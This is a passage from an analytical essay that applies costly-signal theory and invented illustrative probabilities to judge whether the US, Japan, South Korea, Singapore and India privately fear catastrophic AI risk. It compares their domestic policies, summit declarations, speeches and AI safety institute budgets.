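Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was blunter at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the month Britain removed "Safety" from its AI institute's name. He warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and, in the passage García Martínez quotes, added that it "must be avoided at all costs". He was clear about how severe the outcome would be but did not say how likely it was. If he meant "at all costs" literally, his government should have been willing to make some sacrifices to prevent it. It had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in May 2026 ControlAI was still collecting signatures for a statement asking it to keep that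 promise.

### When a costly act reveals a belief

A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take if it didn't hold the stated belief or intention. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government sinks costs when it spends something upfront that it can't recover, such as the money for a testing laboratory. It ties its hands when it does something that will make it suffer later if it goes back on its word, such as making a public pledge that voters will remember.

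*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea to AI and added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are those a government commits to keep paying, like the A$7.9 million a year for Australia's institute. A government incurs reducible costs at the start but can earn them back by doing what it promised.

All this assumes that the government wants others to believe it is concerned. A government that hides its concern does not, so Robert Jervis's 1970 distinction between signals and indices is more helpful. A signal gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is behaviour that observers think is tied to what the actor really believes or can do, which makes it harder to fake. To detect hidden concern, a researcher should look for indices such as emergency exercises, transfers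 of good analysts, or spending that outsiders were not supposed to notice.

An act's price is not enough to make it informative. Let c be the cost of an act, b the benefits that have nothing to do with catastrophe, and v the value that the government places on the reduction in catastrophic risk. The government acts if b + v is greater than c. If it is unconcerned, v is zero and it acts only if b is greater than c. The act therefore separates concerned governments from unconcerned ones only if

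b < c < b + v

For Australia's institute, c is A$29.8 million over the first four years. If better advice to regulators and goodwill among allies were worth A$35 million to the government, it would have founded the institute without any fear of catastrophe. If they were worth A$20 million, it must have valued the reduction in risk at A$9.8 million or more, which is about two lives at A$5 million per life saved. In a country of about 27 million people, a government would expect to save that many lives if it thought the institute cut the chance of extinction by one in 14 million. Even in this second, more favourable case, the government would have needed very little concern about catastrophe to found the institute.

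A small budget doesn't prove that officials think the danger is small, since they may doubt that a few dozen people in Canberra can reduce it.

Observers can also attribute a costly act to the wrong motive. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces around the world on high alert to show its resolve to Moscow. According to Katagiri and Min, many Soviet leaders were baffled and decided that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

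### The United States in 2026

In 2026, President Trump dismissed fears that AI might cause human extinction, while a US executive order set up a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. The order could reflect concern that the President would not admit, but governments test AI models for several reasons, and each implies further evidence to look for.

| Motive | Does it explain a classified cyber assessment? | What else it predicts |
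|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Partly | Tests for biological weapons and loss of control, and a power to stop a release |
| Ordinary cyber defence | Yes | Fast warnings to banks, utilities and agencies about weaknesses |
| Access to models | Yes | Early military and intelligence use of the same models |
| Alliance | Weakly, since few allies would see the results | Joint tests and shared findings |
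| Prestige | Weakly, since secret results impress few people | Public announcements |

Ordinary cyber defence is the simplest explanation. When the Institute for Security and Technology asked about AI and cyberattacks, 90 per cent of those who answered rated the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws as a critical or high risk. Even an official who thinks the idea of extinction is absurd has good reason to find out which models can find and exploit such flaws.

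A wish for access to frontier models could also explain the government's interest in testing them. In a June 2026 memorandum, the President directed the Pentagon to speed up the adoption of frontier models by its forces and intelligence analysts, and an agency that plans to use a model needs to know what it can do. The White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models was voluntary, so it did not give officials the power to stop a release. A government that feared catastrophe would be expected to seek that power.

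Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president who feared catastrophe would sign such an order with probability 0.8, and one who worried only about ordinary cyberattacks would sign it with probability 0.7. The order would then favour hidden concern by a ratio of only 1.14. The dismissal is probably stronger evidence, and it points towards low concern. Suppose an unconcerned president would publicly dismiss extinction with probability 0.5, and a concerned one with probability 0.2, because some concerned presidents would rather reassure people than keep quiet. The dismissal would then favour low concern by a ratio of 2.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour low concern by about 2.2 to 1, which would raise its probability from 50 to 69 per cent.

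An act that damaged the administration's aims would be far stronger evidence of concern. The administration has argued for speed and worries about China's progress, so an order to delay a leading American model would work against both priorities. If officials cited loss of control as the reason, few of the other motives could explain the order.

Rules about nuclear weapons deal more directly with catastrophe, but governments may give up little by adopting them. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. If Congress enacted it, the ban would bind the government by law. But American policy already kept AI out of launch decisions, so the ban would only stop the military from doing something it did not plan to do. The committee left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, which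 might have restricted the military more.

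## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India: the same governments before different audiences

If officials leave catastrophe out of a document because of who will read it, their wording should change when the audience does. A researcher can test this by comparing what one government tells its own companies and citizens with what it tells other governments. The government's actions provide a check on both, since some are hard to explain unless officials hold a certain belief. In this test, low framing means that officials are concerned about catastrophe but describe it in milder terms, or omit it, for at least one audience.

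Two texts may differ for reasons other than their audiences. AI changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that a strategy and a speech from different years may differ because officials learned something in between. Authorship may also differ, since no single government chooses the wording when 28 governments negotiate a declaration. The cleanest comparison is between two texts that one government wrote by itself, for different readers, within a few months.

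Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have all published domestic AI policies and attended the same summits, and each has set up an AI safety institute. This section does not assume that they think alike, and studies that cluster national strategies do not put the four in a group of their own.

### Summit wording follows the host

| Text | Convener | Which of the four joined | Gravest terms |
|---|---|---|---|
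| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | All four | "Catastrophic" harm; problems of control |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Japan, South Korea, Singapore | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | All four | "Severe risks"; models that evade human oversight |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Singapore convened the scientists who wrote it | None, as governments did not sign | Loss of control |
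| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | All four | None |

The declarations do not name their drafters. A host usually circulates the first draft and settles objections, so it has more influence over the wording than a guest.

Every country represented at Bletchley agreed to the declaration, so a signature is at most weak evidence that a government was concerned. A government that found the idea of catastrophic harm absurd could have stayed away or asked for weaker wording, but outsiders don't know which governments asked for what.

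The result of comparing domestic and international documents can depend on the choice of summit. Governments wrote each summit text for other governments, but the 2023 Bletchley Declaration used the word "catastrophic", the text from six months later used "severe", and neither idea appears in the New Delhi Declaration, which more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed. For most of these countries, a researcher would find a wide gap between domestic and international documents when using the Bletchley text, but almost none when using the New Delhi text.

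The wording is better evidence of the two hosts' views. South Korea co-chaired the meeting where ministers wrote about AI escaping human oversight, so its officials at least had to consider that passage. India could have kept the phrase "severe risks" but instead produced a declaration about access to AI, growth and voluntary cooperation on trustworthy systems. It may have chosen mild wording to win over countries such as the United States, which had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris.

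The Singapore Consensus is good evidence of what a group of AI researchers thinks, but it is not a government statement. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, met in Singapore in April 2025 and sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after deployment. Their priorities included ways of assessing loss-of-control risk. Singapore's government convened the meeting, which should be weighed as evidence of its views like any other government action, but no minister signed the findings.

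### Japan: a change of date, not of audience

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025. Article 3(4) is the gravest passage in the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The article warns that AI used for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods could facilitate "use for crimes, leak of personal information, copyright infringement" and other harm to people's daily lives. None of the law's 28 articles mentions catastrophe, extinction, weapons or loss of control, even in other words. The law also has no fines and no duties tied to computing power.

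The law requires the government to adopt a basic plan. There have been two so far, and Japan wrote a statement by itself for a foreign audience at about the same time as each.

| | For readers at home | For other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | First plan: errors, bias, crime, privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks | Prime Minister's message to the New Delhi summit: "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" |
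| July 2026 | Second plan: autonomous cyberattacks, chains of malfunctions, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction | Statement at the UN: misinformation, privacy, cybersecurity |

The largest change is between Japan's two plans, which the Cabinet Office wrote for the same readers. The first, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), gives cyberattacks as its only example of a national security risk and includes "to dispel public anxiety" among its aims. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) describes AI's risks as "increasingly complex and serious" and proposes evaluating frontier AI to deter threats to national security. It also gives the police the lead in responding to "various forms of terrorism including CBRNE terrorism", meaning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

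New models are the most likely reason for the change. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government revised the plan after only six months, with systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said in May that finding the weaknesses Mythos might exploit was a "race against time" (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, 2026). A researcher who compared the December plan with a summer speech to a foreign audience could easily mistake this change over time for a difference between audiences.

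Within each period, Japan was no more alarming abroad than at home. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, Takaichi (2026) spoke of minimising AI's risks within a trustworthy "ecosystem", much as the December plan does. At the UN, parliamentary vice-minister Yohei Onishi, in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, listed misinformation, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and cybersecurity threats, and said frontier AI was making them more serious. His list omits terrorism, which the plan from the same month includes. A short speech has less room than a 25-page plan, so the omission may mean little. Still, if the low-framing explanation were right that a government voices worry to its peers and reassures its own public, we would expect the speech to be more alarming than the plan.

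Takaichi's other appearances fit the same pattern. When she met the heads of AI companies, she emphasised the risk to children's safety, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In November 2026 she called for international cooperation on AI at a French-hosted meeting on AI safety (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). She did not sign the closing document, as Ziegler (2026) noted in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

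That document, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, which would matter most if an AI system escaped control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but the French group CeSIA considered it too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government might decline to sign because it found the promises too weak or objected to another part, so Japan's missing signature is weak evidence of low concern.

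Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look out for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for models that copy themselves. Because Japan chaired the process, the code is better evidence of its views than a statement it signed as a guest. However, the White House had used very similar wording in July 2023 for the voluntary commitments it obtained from American companies, so the phrases may have come from the US government. In its domestic guidelines for business, Japan also told developers of advanced systems to follow the code.

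### What Japan's officials told each other

On 7 April 2026, officials in Japan's Cabinet Office presented other ministries with draft slides on strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute. The slides, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), are public but much franker than the basic plans. The officials wrote that the institute could not evaluate AI models by itself, did not check them for hidden backdoors, and had ended up producing only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money.

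On national security, the Japanese slides also propose that one of the institute's missions be to deter events that threaten the nation's safety, including harm to people's lives and property as AI develops and spreads. The July plan, in English, has a similar phrase, "deterring events that threaten national security", but doesn't mention lives. The slides use *anzen*, the ordinary word for safety, where the English plan has "security". The roadmap to fiscal 2028 includes tests of whether AI can help people make chemical or biological weapons, listed in the same entry as deepfakes and copyright infringement.

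These tests do not necessarily concern mass death. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, for example, was chemical terrorism but killed fewer than 20 people. The slides contain no figure for how many deaths the officials had in mind.

Loss of control does not appear among the planned tests. The officials had clearly heard of the problem, because another slide describes a British and Canadian fund for research on keeping rapidly advancing AI in line with human values. The roadmap also marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The July plan mentions that "AI creating AI" has become possible, but as an example of progress. The omission is slightly stronger evidence of low concern than the risk's absence from a growth strategy would be, because these officials were willing to criticise their own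 institute in writing and did not raise the danger where it obviously belonged.

Money and staff show similar priorities. The institute had 31 staff in April, some of them part-time, and received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A year later the government set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen it, 23 times as much. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, that is nearly half of what Britain's institute started with. Most of the listed uses are ordinary: checking Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents, and the safety of robots that work beside people. The only item on frontier models is a study of how to evaluate them before release.

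Takaichi asked in December 2025 for the institute to have a staff of 200, as in Britain, but the April roadmap aims for 60 and then 100. To help reach those targets, the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials. Three would work on AI security and national security, and five on guidelines and certification for fields such as health care and finance. Few foreigners will notice these transfers, but they suggest that security is a real though secondary part of the institute's work.

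The Japan AI Safety Institute has published no test for weapons or loss of control. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety through fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and describes evaluation guides, open-source tools and joint tests with foreign institutes. The institute promises to evaluate the misuse of frontier AI in future. If it does, it will become harder to tell whether a lack of published tests reflects low concern or secrecy, because the Cabinet Office wants to use security clearances to protect the institute's information.

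Masaaki Taira, who chairs the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters, is the only Japanese politician in this section whose vocabulary may have changed with his audience. The proposal he handed to Prime Minister Takaichi in May warned of cyberattacks using Mythos. According to a newsletter from the Boston Global Forum, an American non-profit, he gave a speech that named biological weapons, AI systems that evolve by themselves and, as the ultimate danger, "the loss of human control". The newsletter does not quote him directly on the last danger, so the phrase may be its own. Taira was also not a minister, so the speech shows at most that the idea was circulating near the Prime Minister.

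### South Korea: a mild law and a tiger

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Unlike the Japanese law, it requires developers whose systems exceed a set amount of training compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents (Article 32). The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach it.

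The article does not name the risks, but its compute threshold suggests that legislators had dangers from highly capable models in mind. Training compute is a poor guide to whether a system will discriminate against job applicants and a better one to how capable it is in general. The law's rules on "high-impact" AI also cover hiring software of any size, so preventing unfair hiring would not require a compute threshold.

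South Korea may also have borrowed its compute threshold, since the same figure appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California's SB 53. A government with very little concern about catastrophic risk could have accepted the rule, because it imposed little burden. When the law took effect, the science ministry indicated that no model yet met all the conditions, and a company that ignores an order to comply risks a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000.

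The ministry was more explicit when it opened the country's AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Its announcement, written in Korean for a domestic audience, gave three sources of risk as reasons for having the institute: the technology's limitations, human misuse and loss of control over AI. At the launch, the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a body that would help Korean companies compete rather than regulate them. The two descriptions are compatible, but the director's remarks did not mention loss of control.

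President Lee Jae-myung's speeches show the sharpest contrast between audiences. When he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, he borrowed an image from Geoffrey Hinton and compared today's AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people, or to be as lovable as the tiger in the film *KPop Demon Hunters*. Six weeks later he asked the National Assembly to approve a budget with a large increase for AI, and warned that a country that falls a day behind in the age of AI will fall a generation behind.

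Lee gave the two speeches close together, but one was about peace and security and the other about spending, so the subject changed along with the audience. Korean media also covered the tiger speech widely, and a president who wanted to hide his fear from voters or investors would hardly have voiced it in front of television cameras in New York. Lee's choice of topic is better evidence of his concern than his metaphor. South Korea held the council's presidency that month, which an elected member does only once or twice in a two-year term, and it devoted its main event to AI. It could have done so partly for prestige, since Lee also wants the country to be one of the world's three leading AI powers.

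### Singapore: grave words in a guide for companies

Singapore published its current national AI strategy in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Like most strategies, it is mainly about talent, computing power and adoption, and it lists a "trusted environment" as one of ten enabling conditions. Singapore's strongest domestic passage on risk is in a document for industry, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* of May 2024.

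Most of that framework is responsible-AI language about accountability, data, testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. But one of its nine parts covers safety and alignment research, and it recommends testing trained models for new abilities to detect dangerous ones early. Its examples are autonomous replication and long-term planning. A model copying itself without permission is a standard loss-of-control scenario. The government's own agency describes this risk to companies, the audience a worried government would hide it from under the low-framing explanation.

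The agency's January 2026 framework for AI agents contains nothing comparable. It covers mistaken, unauthorised and biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. An unauthorised action could in principle lead to something much worse, but the framework is about what a bank or hospital should do before letting an agent handle its accounts or records. This narrower purpose explains the milder wording at least as well as a loss of interest does.

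Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used graver language abroad, but about a different danger. He warned the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that AI-enabled weapons might act without human oversight and that AI had greatly increased the risk of nuclear escalation. A nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but officials can fear one without thinking that a frontier model will ever resist correction or help a terrorist make a virus. The speech also predates the framework by eight months, so the two differ in date, subject and speaker as well as audience.

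In 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The centre had received S$50 million in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, for research on trustworthy digital technology in general. That funding is therefore not evidence of concern about frontier AI, although later accounts may list it as the institute's budget.

The institute's published tests deal more with everyday risks than catastrophic ones. It helped lead joint exercises that included Japan and South Korea. One checked whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy, crime and intellectual property. Another tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Neither tested whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction or evade human control. The cybersecurity tests come closest, since a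 model that can break into computers would also be harder to contain.

The conference behind the Singapore Consensus is the strongest sign that Singapore's government is interested in loss of control. A government that thought the subject was nonsense would probably have chosen another. But Singapore benefits from being a place where American and Chinese researchers can meet, whatever the topic, so its government could have found the conference worthwhile without fearing catastrophe.

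### India: stronger wording at home than abroad

India has no AI law. Its main domestic text is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by a committee under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran and published by the electronics and IT ministry in November 2025. Its list of risks includes malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, threats to national security and loss of control. The example it gives of loss of control is AI that disrupts public order and safety, which falls well short of extinction. Japan's basic plans, South Korea's law and Singapore's strategy, which are those countries' main domestic texts, don't give loss of control its own heading.

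The guidelines also show how little India would give up to reduce such risks. One of their seven principles is that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". They recommend assessing risk using evidence of actual harm in India. This is sensible for biased loan decisions, which happen often enough to produce such evidence, but it gives almost no weight to a catastrophe that has never happened. An official who followed the method could list loss of control as a risk and never have a reason to act on it.

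Prime Minister Narendra Modi had been milder still in front of foreign leaders at the Paris AI summit, which he co-chaired in February 2025. He acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but answered that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This comes closer to a dismissal than anything the other three governments' leaders said, though it could also be an appeal for people to stay in charge. A year later, India hosted a summit whose declaration did not mention the danger.

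India's gap is therefore the opposite of the one that low framing predicts for summits. The Paris speech came nine months before the guidelines, so the government may have changed its mind in between. But the New Delhi Declaration came only three months after the guidelines, and it leaves out loss of control, which the guidelines had listed. India either failed to get it included or did not try.

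India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners rather than a single laboratory. It belongs to the "safe and trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees. When the cabinet approved the programme in 2024, that part received about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Its early projects dealt with bias, privacy, explainability and deepfakes. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists ten members of the international network of such institutes. India is not among them, although the network met in New Delhi during India's summit.

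Safety's small share of spending does not prove that India's government has little concern about catastrophe, because testing models costs far less than buying chips. Even a government that took catastrophe seriously might spend 50 times as much on computing as on safety. India's ratio of computing to safety spending was more than 200 to 1, though, and none of the safety projects addressed weapons or loss of control.

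### Verdicts

| | Gravest words at home | Gravest words abroad, in the government's own voice | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (2026) | Cyber threats from frontier AI (2026) | About 30 staff; 8.8 billion yen set aside; weapons tests planned |
| South Korea | Loss of control (2024) | AI as a possible beast that devours people (2025) | Loss of control among its stated purposes; joint tests of agents |
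| Singapore | Autonomous replication (2024) | Nuclear escalation (2023) | S$50 million that predates its AI safety role; joint tests of languages and agents |
| India | Loss of control (2025) | Worry about superior machines, set aside (2025) | About 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI; bias, privacy and deepfakes |

In the verdicts below, "supported" means the evidence fits an explanation clearly better than its rivals, and "contradicted" means the evidence clearly weighs against that explanation. Both verdicts are provisional. "Undetermined" covers everything else, including mixed evidence.

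| | Low concern | Low framing | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Undetermined | Contradicted | On concern: a weapons test that leads officials to delay or restrict a model. On framing: an earlier confidential paper that treats loss of control as grave |
| South Korea | Contradicted | Undetermined | On concern: internal advice that dismissed the danger when officials founded the institute. On framing: a draft of the law from which officials cut the danger to reassure investors |
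| Singapore | Undetermined | Contradicted | On concern: a budget paper that justifies the 2025 conference by the danger, or only by prestige. On framing: an instruction to keep such dangers out of texts for companies |
| India | Supported | Contradicted | On concern: a funded test for loss of control or weapons. On framing: minutes showing that India pressed for graver wording in private |

The verdict on South Korea's concern is the most open to challenge. The compute rule and the metaphor are weak evidence because neither required much of the government. The stronger evidence is that the ministry named loss of control as a reason for founding an institute, and that Lee later used a scarce diplomatic opportunity to raise AI's dangers. An unconcerned government might have done either, but it is less likely to have done both. Together, these actions contradict low concern about losing control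 of AI. It remains unknown how many deaths, if any, Korean officials fear.

For Japan, the planned weapons tests and the larger budget are evidence against low concern, while the absence of loss of control from a frank working paper is evidence for it. The case against low framing is stronger, because the government had several chances to speak more gravely abroad and took none of them. Takaichi intends to host an AI summit in Japan as soon as possible, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and this may provide a better test because Japanese officials would circulate the first draft. If they included loss of control in that draft but the next basic plan, due by the summer of 2027, left it out again, low framing would become a serious possibility.
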